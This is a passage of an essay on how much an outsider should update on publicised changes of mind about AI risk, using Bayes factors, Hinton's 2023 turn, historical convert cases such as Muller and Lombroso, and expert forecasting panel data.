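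Suppose a sceptic puts p(doom) at 2% today. She thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will do most software engineering within three years, and she knows that seeing this would raise her estimate to 10%. Her estimate today has to equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Even if her estimate would fall to zero if this didn't happen, that average is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. She should therefore raise her estimate now, decide that such progress is less likely than she thought, or conclude that it wouldn't be much evidence of danger.

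The rule applies equally to worried people. Suppose someone puts the chance of doom at 50%, is 90% sure that the next generation of models will behave well, and would lower his estimate to 20% if they did. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if bad behaviour would make him certain of doom, his estimate today should be at most 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28%.

The rule applies only to changes that the person expects to be justified. If someone expects to be swept up in a panic, or to grow calmer after taking a job at an AI company, that expectation gives them no reason to change their mind now.

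Much of Hinton's alarm in 2023 was predictable. He already doubted in 2015 that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, so he could have foreseen that he would be frightened once such machines seemed close.

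## Have converts been right in other scientific disputes?

Nobody yet knows whether the converts in the AI debate are right. In some older disputes the answer is now known, or at least well supported, so we can check whether a bystander who followed the people who changed sides would have reached it. Sometimes they would have, but at other times they would have been misled, as when an eminent sceptic came to believe that tables could move by themselves.

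### Richard Muller and the temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, had long criticised mainstream climate science. By his own account, around 2009 he found problems in earlier studies that made him doubt whether the world was warming. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded the Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature project to redo the analysis. Common Dreams (2012), a progressive news site, reports that the project received $150,000 from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. The foundation and its petrochemical billionaire founder had often backed groups that deny climate change, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Prominent climate change denier now admits he was wrong*. If the money had any influence, it should have pushed the project towards finding less warming.

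The project analysed 14.4 million temperature readings from land stations, according to NCSE, an American organisation that defends science teaching. Muller's team designed the analysis to address the sceptics' main objections.

| Objection | What Berkeley Earth did |
|---|---|
| Cities have grown up around thermometers and warmed them | Repeated the analysis with rural stations only |
| Earlier groups used fewer than 20% of the available stations | Used nearly all of them |
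| Many stations are of poor quality | Analysed good and poor stations separately |
| Researchers adjust the data by hand | Automated the whole process |

None of these problems turned out to matter much. The land had warmed by about 1.4°C in 250 years, including 0.8°C in the last 50. Muller's change of view became news in October 2011, when he accepted that the warming was real, according to Physics Today's *High-profile former climate skeptic* (2012). In July 2012 he went further, writing "Call me a converted skeptic" in the New York Times and adding that humans were almost entirely the cause.

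Muller's evidence about the cause of the warming was weaker. In *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (2012), he explains that the team compared the shape of the temperature rise with simple mathematical curves, solar activity, world population and carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide fitted best by far, and the team found no trace of the sunspot record in the temperature data. But many things have risen fairly smoothly since 1750, and a good fit can't show which of them warmed the planet. Muller granted that the match didn't prove carbon dioxide was the cause and argued only that any rival explanation would have to fit at least as well. His conclusion has held up for the period since the late nineteenth century. In 2021 the United Nations' climate panel estimated that humans had caused essentially all the warming over that period.

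It is less clear how far Muller had moved. PBS NewsHour (2012) placed him among people who deny that the climate is changing. His announcement drew criticism from both sides, including the objection that he had never rejected warming outright. In a 2004 column for MIT's Technology Review, he attacked a well-known graph of past temperatures but also wrote that he was concerned about global warming and thought human emissions might contribute to it. He also had a new book out when he announced his conversion, as Science Friday's *Changing Views About A Changing Climate* (2012) mentioned.

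The objection matters to anyone who treats Muller's change of mind as evidence. Suppose he ended up 95% sure that humans were warming the planet. His change of mind implies a Bayes factor of about 1,900 if he started at 1%, but only about 13 if he started at 60%.

Muller's change of mind doesn't affect the strength of the evidence from the temperature record. Berkeley Earth put its data and programs online, so people who distrusted him could look for mistakes. If growing cities had produced the warming, rural stations would have shown much less of it. A lifelong believer in global warming who published the same analysis would have provided the same evidence, though perhaps fewer sceptics would have read it.

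### Cesare Lombroso and the moving table

Cesare Lombroso, an Italian psychiatrist famous for his theory that some people are born criminals, had been a strong sceptic of spiritism. He wrote in 1909 that if there was ever "an individual in the world opposed to spiritism", it was him. White Crow Books' *When Professors Were Kissed by Spirits* (2023) quotes the remark and adds that he had spent years laughing at reports of floating tables.

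Lombroso was describing himself long after his conversion, but what he wrote before it partly supports his account. In *Becoming Eusapia*, the historians de Ceglia and Leporiere (2022) quote an 1888 article in which he said that he and his friends laughed at spiritualism, but wondered in the same sentence whether they were mistaken. He had also argued that telepathy was left over from an animal stage of evolution, so he had rejected spirits but not every kind of psychic power.

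A wealthy spiritualist named Chiaia replied to the article by inviting Lombroso to test Eusapia Palladino, an illiterate former maid who worked as a medium in Naples. Lombroso agreed on condition that the room was "as bright as day", because without light there was no security against deception. Chiaia refused, and Lombroso declined to attend. When Chiaia asked again in 1891, Lombroso dropped that condition. He asked only that he could inspect the room and that nobody tell the press in advance.

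At the first séance the sitters heard a bell ringing in the air. One of them hid near Palladino and lit a match to catch the trick, and the man in charge rebuked him. After the second séance, when some people had left, a coffee table moved towards Palladino in full light while she was still tied to her chair. De Ceglia and Leporiere think this probably convinced Lombroso. He said he was ashamed of having fought the possibility of such "facts", although he still rejected the theory that spirits caused them. Over the following years he came to accept that theory too.

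Investigators soon learned how Palladino produced many of her effects. In 1892 the newspaper editor Eugenio Torelli Viollier published drawings of how she freed a hand from the people holding her. In the dark, the people on either side can both be touching the same hand while each believes they hold a different one, which leaves the other hand free to ring a bell. Members of the Society for Psychical Research caught her cheating at Cambridge in 1895. In New York in 1909 the psychologist Hugo Münsterberg had a man slide along the floor under the curtain behind her. He found that she had taken her foot out of her shoe and was reaching backwards to move a guitar and a table with her toes. Nobody established how the coffee table moved in Naples, but a hidden thread would have been enough.

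Lombroso's early doubts did not protect him because he underestimated how easily he could be fooled, and so greatly overrated the evidence. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a medium has real powers. He expects a medium with real powers to move the table half the time, and a cheat to move it undetected once in 1,000 attempts. If the table moves, he applies a Bayes factor of 500 and his probability rises to 33%. A conjuror with the same prior, who thinks a cheat would succeed three times in ten, applies a factor of 1.7 and stays below 0.2%.

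The psychiatrist Augusto Tamburini attended the same séances, also as a sceptic, and said they had not given him a scientific demonstration. Newspapers had much less reason to publicise that, so anyone who followed only the conversions would have missed part of the evidence.

Lombroso's change of mind encouraged other scientists to study Palladino, and several came to believe that some of her effects were real. Few had been firm sceptics. The physiologist Charles Richet and the physicist Oliver Lodge had investigated thought transference before they met her. The astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli, who joined a series of 17 sittings in Milan in 1892, had taken no interest in spiritualism. He had poor eyesight and no experience of such tests, and he complained that whenever the investigators proposed a clearer test, Palladino said it would make success impossible. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered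 natural selection independently of Darwin, is a better example of a sceptic who converted. He had described himself as a confirmed materialist before he began attending séances with other mediums in the 1860s.

Her supporters admitted that she sometimes cheated, especially when she was tired, but insisted that cheating could not explain everything. Lodge recommended treating her as a delicate instrument whose ways investigators had to learn and humour. Supporters could then count a successful séance in her favour, blame a failed one on the investigators, and treat the exposure of a trick as evidence against that trick alone.

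Greater expertise did not always help. A commission in Paris that included Pierre and Marie Curie used measuring instruments and repeatedly caught Palladino cheating, but still concluded that the tricks did not explain everything it had seen. A team that knew about conjuring reached a similar conclusion in Naples in 1908, and one of its members, Hereward Carrington, became her manager. Münsterberg's helper had an advantage because neither Palladino nor Carrington knew he was there. In the century since, nobody has moved a table by psychic power under conditions that others can repeat.

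### A sceptic and a believer run the same experiment

The psychologist Richard Wiseman doubts that psychic powers exist, while the parapsychologist Marilyn Schlitz has argued that some do. Both had tested whether people's bodies respond when somebody they can't see stares at them, and only Schlitz had found that they do. In 1995 the two ran the experiment together at Wiseman's university to find out why their results differed.

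Wiseman and Schlitz report in *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* that they each tested 16 people. Each participant sat with electrodes on two fingers to record the electrical changes in the skin that accompany arousal. The experimenter sat in a room about 20 metres away, where a closed-circuit television showed the participant. In half of the 32 half-minute trials, the experimenter stared at the screen and concentrated on the participant. In the other half, the experimenter directed their attention elsewhere. The participant didn't know the order of the trials.

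Schlitz's participants responded differently when she was staring (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). These p-values are the chance of a result at least as striking if staring has no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Each experimenter got the result they expected. However, two results on opposite sides of that threshold may not differ much from each other, and a direct comparison of the two groups was not significant (p = 0.17). Wiseman and Schlitz also did not assign participants at random. Most went to whichever experimenter was free, and a few friends and colleagues were assigned in advance.

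They repeated the study at Schlitz's institute with 35 participants each, and again only her participants showed a significant effect (p = 0.05, against 0.69 for his). But the parapsychologist Roe (2016) reports in *Experimenter as Participant* that Schlitz's participants were less aroused when she stared at them this time, the opposite of the first study's result. If so, her two effects nearly cancel. Weighted by number of participants, an effect size of 0.50 for 16 people and one of −0.33 for 35 people average about −0.07.

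The third study, which appears in the Parapsychological Association's *Proceedings of Presented Papers* (2005), had 100 participants and better safeguards, including a steel-walled, soundproofed chamber for the participants. Sometimes one experimenter greeted the participant and the other did the staring, to test whether Schlitz's manner with people mattered or only her staring. It made no significant difference who did the greeting or who did the staring, and the average effect was almost exactly zero. Only 25 people had Schlitz in both roles, the arrangement used in the earlier studies. A real effect of the size she had previously reported would have reached significance only about half the time with so few people, so the failure to find one in that group is fairly weak evidence by itself.

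Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006), in *Of two minds*, left two explanations open. Either the first two results were due to chance or undetected flaws, or staring has a real effect that something in the third study disrupted. They suggested in the conference version that the experimenters might have lost enthusiasm, and predicted that sceptics would prefer the first explanation and believers the second.

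The first explanation is simpler, and it fits the fact that the effect disappeared when the controls improved. The second is hard to test, because anyone can blame a failure on the experimenter's mood. Wiseman and Schlitz had even considered that both of them might be using psychic powers to get the results they wanted. Roe objects to this kind of explanation because powers without known limits could account for anything. According to the Center for Inquiry (2000), Wiseman has also suggested that other positive results in the field may reflect a habit of leaving failures unpublished. That can't explain the joint studies, because he and Schlitz published both sets of results.

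Neither experimenter changed sides. The project shows that opponents can agree on every detail of a test and still disagree about what the result means. Isch and colleagues contacted this project's authors, among others, for their survey.

### How geologists came to accept continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and matching fossils and rocks are found on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, particularly in the United States. One of their best objections was that Wegener had no workable mechanism. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak, but the continents had in fact moved.

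The evidence that changed most minds came from magnetism. As lava cools, it records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s British researchers used ancient rocks to work out where the magnetic pole had been at different times. Rocks in Europe and North America gave two different paths for the pole, which roughly coincide if the Atlantic is closed. Keith Runcorn, who had argued against continental drift, accepted it in 1956 because of this work. Many others thought the magnetism of such old rocks was too unreliable.

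The ocean floor provided a better test. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and researchers had dated the recent reversals using lava on land. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews reasoned that if new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, it should carry stripes magnetised in alternating directions, with the same pattern on each side of the ridge. If the floor moves four centimetres a year, rock that formed at the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, should lie about 31 kilometres from the ridge on both sides. Older stripes should lie further out, at distances that match the dates of earlier reversals.

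James Heirtzler and Xavier Le Pichon, of Columbia University's Lamont observatory, argued against this interpretation in 1965. The next year their colleague Walter Pitman plotted measurements that the research ship *Eltanin* had made across a ridge in the South Pacific. The pattern was almost perfectly symmetrical and matched the dates from land. Heirtzler and Le Pichon changed their minds. Lynn Sykes, also at Lamont, then used earthquake records to test a separate prediction about the faults that cross the ridges. If the sea floor is spreading, the two sides of such a fault should slip in the opposite direction to the one its shape suggests, and Sykes found that they do.

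By about 1970 most earth scientists accepted that continents move, although Jeffreys never did. Radio telescopes and satellites have since measured the movement directly, at a few centimetres a year.

A bystander who trusted Heirtzler and Le Pichon in 1966 would have been right to do so. But a bystander who listened only to converts would have ignored the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who had supported continental drift since the 1920s. Du Toit was correct and had good evidence from rocks and fossils, though it persuaded few of his opponents.

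### What the reliable conversions had in common

| Case | New data open to others | Expertise in the matter itself | Would the evidence have looked different if the claim were false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muller | Yes, with the programs | Yes, within his team | Yes for warming, less clearly for its cause |
| Lombroso | No | No, he was not an expert on trickery | Hardly, since a good trickster could produce the same effects |
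| Wiseman and Schlitz (no conversion) | Methods and results published | Yes, on both sides | Yes, unless a real effect can vanish for unknown reasons |
| Continental drift | Yes, from several research groups | Yes | Yes, since nothing else predicted matching stripes on both sides |

The last column matters most because it concerns the Bayes factor directly. The other two are useful mainly because outsiders often can't assess the Bayes factor themselves. Expertise helps a convert judge how often the same evidence would turn up if the claim were false, and the Curies show that brilliance in a neighbouring subject is a poor substitute for it. Open data lets other people check the convert's judgment.

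The size of the conversion mattered very little. Lombroso moved much further than Muller may have done, and he said so more dramatically.

These examples don't give a success rate for converts. They were chosen because they are famous, have known or well-supported answers, and point in different directions, so counting how many converts were right would only reflect that choice. To find the rate, researchers would have to list everyone who, across many disputes, changed sides before the answer was known. They would also have to include people who, like Tamburini, looked at the same evidence and didn't change their minds.

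## How much should one publicised change of mind move an outsider?

Nobody has compiled a list of converts and non-converts that would show how often converts turn out to be right. An outsider who hears that a famous sceptic now fears AI therefore has to judge how much weight to give the news. The convert's before-and-after figures show how strong the convert found the evidence. But a new job, new friends or a general mood can also change someone's mind, and an outsider usually can't tell what caused the change.

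### Changes that have nothing to do with truth

Suppose that over some period, evidence would lead 10% of sceptics to change their minds if the danger claim is true, and 0.4% if it is false. One sceptic's change of mind then has a Bayes factor of 10/0.4 = 25. Now suppose that a further 5% would change their minds in either case, for reasons unrelated to the truth. The totals become 15% and 5.4%, and the factor falls to about 2.8. In general:

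Bayes factor = (a + f) / (b + f)

Here *a* is the share of sceptics whom evidence would persuade if the claim is true, *b* is the share whom evidence would persuade if it is false, and *f* is the share who would change for unrelated reasons either way. With *a* at 10% and *b* at 0.4%, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| f | Bayes factor | Where it takes an observer who started at 5% |
|---|---|---|
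| 0% | 25 | 57% |
| 0.5% | 11.7 | 38% |
| 1% | 7.9 | 29% |
| 5% | 2.8 | 13% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 7% |

Better evidence does little to raise the factor. If evidence never misled anybody, *b* would be zero, but with *f* at 5% the factor would still reach only 3. The outsider gains much more from a reason to think that *f* is small for this particular person, for example that they lost money or friends by changing their mind.

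The formula treats *f* as equal in both cases, which may slightly understate how informative public moods are. A wave of fear after real incidents carries some information if such incidents are more common when the danger is real. However, an outsider who has already read about the incidents should not count them again just because other people are frightened.

### Moves in both directions

An outsider who counts moves toward concern should also count moves toward optimism. Suppose we expect a group of experts to make 8 moves toward concern in a year if the risk is real and 5 if it is not, and 4 moves toward optimism if it is real and 6 if it is not. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

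If people change their minds independently of one another, the number of moves roughly follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* moves is:

P(k) = λᵏ × e⁻ᵏ* / k!, where k* = λ

For 8 moves toward concern, this gives 14.0% if the risk is real and 6.5% if it is not. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two, and the factorials cancel:

(8/5)⁸ × e⁻⁽⁸⁻⁵⁾ ≈ 2.1

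An outsider who stopped there would go from 5% to about 10%. But suppose that 9 people also moved toward optimism. The probability of that is 1.3% if the risk is real and 6.9% if it is not:

(4/6)⁹ × e⁻⁽⁴⁻⁶⁾ ≈ 0.19

Multiplying the two factors gives about 0.41, which lowers the outsider's probability from 5% to 2%. The evidence in both calculations includes the same eight converts.

Even without the optimists, a few conversions can be evidence that the risk is not real. Six conversions toward concern would multiply the odds that the risk is real by 0.84, because six is closer to the five we expect if it is not real than to the eight we expect if it is. The outsider needs some idea of how many conversions to expect before deciding that there have been a lot.

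This example also shows how easily the method can go wrong. Seventeen people changed their minds in total, well above the 12 or 11 we expected, so the rates we invented are probably too low. People may also have changed their minds in groups, which would make large counts more common than the Poisson formula predicts and each extra convert weaker evidence.

### Publicity and the people who stay put

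A sceptic who stays sceptical is weak evidence against the danger claim. With the earlier figures, a sceptic has an 85% chance of staying put if the claim is true and a 94.6% chance if it is false, so each one multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.90. Ten of them together multiply the odds by 0.34, which slightly outweighs the factor of 2.8 from one convert.

Newspapers rarely report that someone has not changed their mind. Suppose there are 50 prominent sceptics and the press will report any conversion. The chance that at least one converts is over 99.9% if the claim is true and about 94% if it is false. News that a prominent sceptic has converted should therefore multiply an outsider's odds that the claim is true by only 1.07. If the outsider had picked that person beforehand and waited to see what they did, the conversion would have multiplied the odds by 2.8.

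The press may also prefer to cover changes of mind in one direction. Within days of Hinton's departure from Google, Fortune (2023) compared him to Paul Revere, who rode to warn American colonists of a British attack, and reported that the rapper Snoop Dogg had picked up his warning. Dalrymple also moved a long way, in the other direction, but people who don't follow AI safety are much less likely to have heard about it.

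If the press reports 80% of moves toward concern and 20% of moves toward optimism, an outsider would hear of about 6 of the 8 moves toward concern in the example and about 2 of the 9 toward optimism. Someone who took these for the full count would calculate a factor of 2.7. Someone who knew the reporting rates could adjust the expected numbers and would get about 1.0. The complete count gave 0.41, so even a perfect correction for publicity doesn't recover the information in the unreported moves.

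Publicity can also make old opinions look like new ones. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nautilus collected the statements that followed within days, including those of Hubinger, Irving and David Krueger, an AI professor who runs a campaign about AI's risks. None of the three reported a change of mind, and Hubinger had explained his worries at length the year before.

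In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic when the claims were not new. He complains that journalists hardly questioned where the claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball rejects the claims, but his complaint would be reasonable even if they were true.

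#### Better stories and worse evidence

A conversion story is more dramatic if the convert used to be a firm sceptic, so people who retell it have a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubt. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) says that the story of how Hinton became the "godfather of AI" has reached "mythic status" in the technology world. His gloomy remarks in 2015 fit badly into a story about an optimist who changed his mind.

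This kind of exaggeration misleads the outsider. If a retelling turns a starting point of 10% into 1%, a later move to 20% seems to carry 11 times as much evidence as it did.

#### Rewards and punishments

Attention, employment and reputation can favour a move in either direction. A researcher who becomes alarmed may get interviews and invitations, but may lose their job or friends at work. One who becomes calmer may find it easier to work at an AI company, but may no longer be welcome in the circles where they made their name.

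Even for one person, it is often unclear whether warning about AI serves their interest. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity in the company for a 1% higher chance of survival. If frightening the public makes that equity less valuable, his warning runs against his interest. Ball argues instead that warnings flatter the company, because the industry cultivates a myth of super-smart men whose genius makes their creations dangerous. Both effects may be real, and an outsider who can't say which is larger shouldn't give Thomas extra credit for courage or discount what he says as marketing.

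### Two kinds of double counting

Several people often react to the same event. Suppose a startling new model has a 60% chance of appearing this year if the danger claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each sceptic who sees the model has a one in three chance of becoming alarmed, whether or not the claim is true, and no sceptic becomes alarmed without it. If one sceptic converts, the outsider learns that the model appeared, which multiplies the odds of the danger claim by 60/40 = 1.5. If five convert, the outsider learns nothing more about the claim, so the factor is still 1.5. Treating the five conversions as independent would give a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

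An outsider who has used the model already knows it appeared, so in this example the conversions add nothing. In real life they usually add a little, because an expert may notice something about the model that the outsider missed.

Something like this probably happened after the Hugging Face break-in. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes a conference in Berkeley where people talked about the incident as a turning point. One leader of an AI company said it had substantially increased his concern about losing control. Much of the conference was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. Pariser doesn't name the speaker, so if the speaker has also given a public warning, readers may count him twice without knowing it.

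The second kind of double counting happens when somebody's estimate already includes other people's opinions. Suppose Anna's own estimate of the risk is 50% and her colleague Ben's is 2%. Out of respect for Ben, Anna publishes the average, 26%. An outsider who wants to weigh them equally then averages 26% with Ben's 2% and gets 14%. This gives Ben's opinion three quarters of the weight instead of half.

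Hinton's 10–20% is not fully independent, because it allows for what other people think. His most recent figure, the 10% for the next decade that he gave the BBC, is even less so. Ball makes clear that Hinton was responding to an estimate by Hubinger. A list that gives 10% for both Hubinger and Hinton may therefore contain one estimate and Hinton's endorsement of it.

### Weighing Hinton's case

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is the most famous one in the debate, so this section estimates how far it should move an outsider. An outsider might start with a 20% chance that AI will surpass human intelligence within 20 years, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. Together these imply a 2% risk from AI that arrives in that period. The ranges below are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

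His percentages for catastrophe are a poor guide to how far he moved. TechSpot reports that he once said he happened to agree with Elon Musk on 10–20%, but called this "just a wild guess". His timeline is better documented. He used to expect that AI might need up to 50 years to surpass people, so he might have given it a 5–20% chance of doing so within 20 years. His later statements suggest 50–80%. The smallest change between these ranges, from 20% to 50%, has a Bayes factor of 4. The largest, from 5% to 80%, has a factor of 76, and a middle one, from 10% to 65%, has a factor of about 17.

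**Could something other than evidence have moved him?** Hinton was 75 and retiring, so he had no employer to please, but he received enormous attention and had long been inclined to pessimism. With *a* still at 10%, a reasonable range for *f* might be 0.5–5%, with 2% in the middle. Dividing *a* by the first step's middle factor of 17 gives a *b* of about 0.6%, so the factor becomes (10 + 2)/(0.6 + 2), or about 4.6. Publicity matters less here than for an unknown researcher, because Hinton was already famous. If the outsider would have heard just as readily of a conversion by any of the three Turing laureates, the factor drops only to 4.2, and the calculation below omits this adjustment.

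**How much of his evidence was new?** Hinton was impressed by language models that anyone could try. But he had also spent his last years at Google looking for learning methods that a brain could use. He found that the larger the networks, the better the standard training method did by comparison. Few outsiders could have learned that for themselves. If they already had half of his evidence, meaning one of two equally strong pieces whose factors multiply to 4.6, the remaining factor is about 2.1.

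He probably learned very little about the danger, because his doubts about controlling smarter machines were years old. He had discovered that digital copies can pool what they learn, which might make such machines slightly harder to control than he had thought. The factor for the danger claim could therefore be between 1 and 1.5, and the best single value is 1.

With the middle values, the outsider's probability for the timeline claim rises from 20% to 35% and the 10% for catastrophe doesn't change, so the overall risk rises from 2% to 3.5%. The last column of the table shows how that 3.5% changes when one assumption varies and the others keep their middle values.

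| Assumption | Least movement | Middle | Most movement | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor implied by his change on the timeline claim | 4 | 17 | 76 | 2.9–3.7% |
| Chance of changing for unrelated reasons (f) | 5% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.9–4.4% |
| Share of his evidence that was new to the outsider | None | Half | All | 2.0–5.4% |
| Bayes factor for the danger claim | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5–5.0% |

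The third assumption matters most. If all of Hinton's evidence was new to the outsider, their estimate of the risk more than doubles, and if none of it was, they have no reason to change it. In May 2023, people who had never used a chatbot could learn a good deal from him. A reader in late 2026 has seen much more capable models than the ones that alarmed Hinton, so his conclusion then should hardly change their estimate.

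Setting every assumption to its most favourable value would raise the risk estimate to 11.5%, mostly because of the timeline. Misreading the headlines can lead to a much larger error. Someone who heard that Hinton had once dismissed the danger, and took his change of mind as a move from 1% to 15% on existential risk itself, would multiply their odds by 17.5 and go from 2% to 26%.

None of this is a reason to ignore Hinton. His arguments may deserve more attention than his change of mind, and an outsider who finds one of them convincing can change their view as far as it justifies.

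### Following the same people over time

Better evidence would come from choosing people before anyone knows who will change their mind, recording their estimates of AI risk and asking them again later. Nobody could then exaggerate their earlier doubts, and the record would include people who became less worried or didn't change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. *Introducing LEAP* announced it as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Participants answer new questions roughly every month and explain their reasoning in writing. The panel's first large report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), drew on 1.7 million words of these explanations.

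Repeated surveys of different people can't show whether individuals changed their minds. AI Impacts' surveys show a large shift in the date by which researchers give a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, that date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But the sample changed with each survey, and the field grew quickly in those years.

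A median can move without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 60 researchers put the risk at 5% and 40 put it at 10%, so the median is 5%. If 30 newcomers join and all say 10%, there are 70 people at 10% and 60 at 5%, and the median doubles to 10%. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so who is in the sample can matter a great deal.

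#### What the panel has found so far

The newest published changes come from the panel's eighth round of questions, in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers with those from the summer of 2025, when the panel first estimated how important AI will be by 2040. On the scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at the top level, 10.

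| Group | Mean in summer 2025 | Mean in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, about 40 (15%) moved up by more than one level, about 29 (11%) moved down by more than one, and the other 195 or so (74%) moved by one level or less. A journalist could have written a truthful article about the 40 who were newly impressed by AI, or about the 29 who were newly unimpressed.

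The split between 40 and 29 is weak evidence by itself. If moves in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen more than one time in five. The means, which also include smaller changes, rose in both groups.

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because both groups moved in the same direction and the superforecasters moved further. This could happen if new evidence favoured the experts' original view, or if the superforecasters were more affected by the mood of the year.

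These changes are also not about danger, because Silver's scale measures how much AI affects society. An AI that cured most diseases would rank very high on it, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The answers are more relevant to the timeline claim, though the scale doesn't measure how capable AI is.

The panel has other limits. Its members read the same news, so 264 forecasts are not 264 independent pieces of evidence. People who answer questions about AI every month may come to think about it differently from their colleagues, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. The institute also revised its account of an early result after a critic pointed out a problem with a question that involved predicting other people's judgments. Its question about artificial general intelligence has the same problem. It asks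 when most panel members will agree that such a system exists, so a member could change their answer because they had changed their mind about the other members.

#### Measuring changes about danger

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The experts put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these figures and contrasts them with Dario Amodei's 25% estimate for extinction within a few decades. The institute has so far published only this baseline and no changes over time. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next round, on AI's benefits, which ended on 7 July, just before the Hugging Face break-in.

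If the institute asks the same people about catastrophe again, it can learn how many of them became more worried after that summer. It may also be able to tell which claim they changed their minds about, because the experts gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. The median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Suppose a panel member holds those two estimates and, leaving out anything in between, gives rapid progress a 30% chance. Their overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. If they later raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their overall risk rises to 6.8%, although they have learned nothing new about the danger. The overall risk also reaches 6.8% if they instead raise the 10% estimate to 18%, because they now think rapid progress would be more dangerous.

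The institute also launched a dashboard in September 2026 on which several leading language models forecast catastrophic risks almost in real time. It will record changes much faster than a panel can. But if the models' forecasts echo published expert opinion, as Kauk suspects the answers in his own study do, a change on the dashboard may partly repeat, after a delay, changes that people have already made in their own views.
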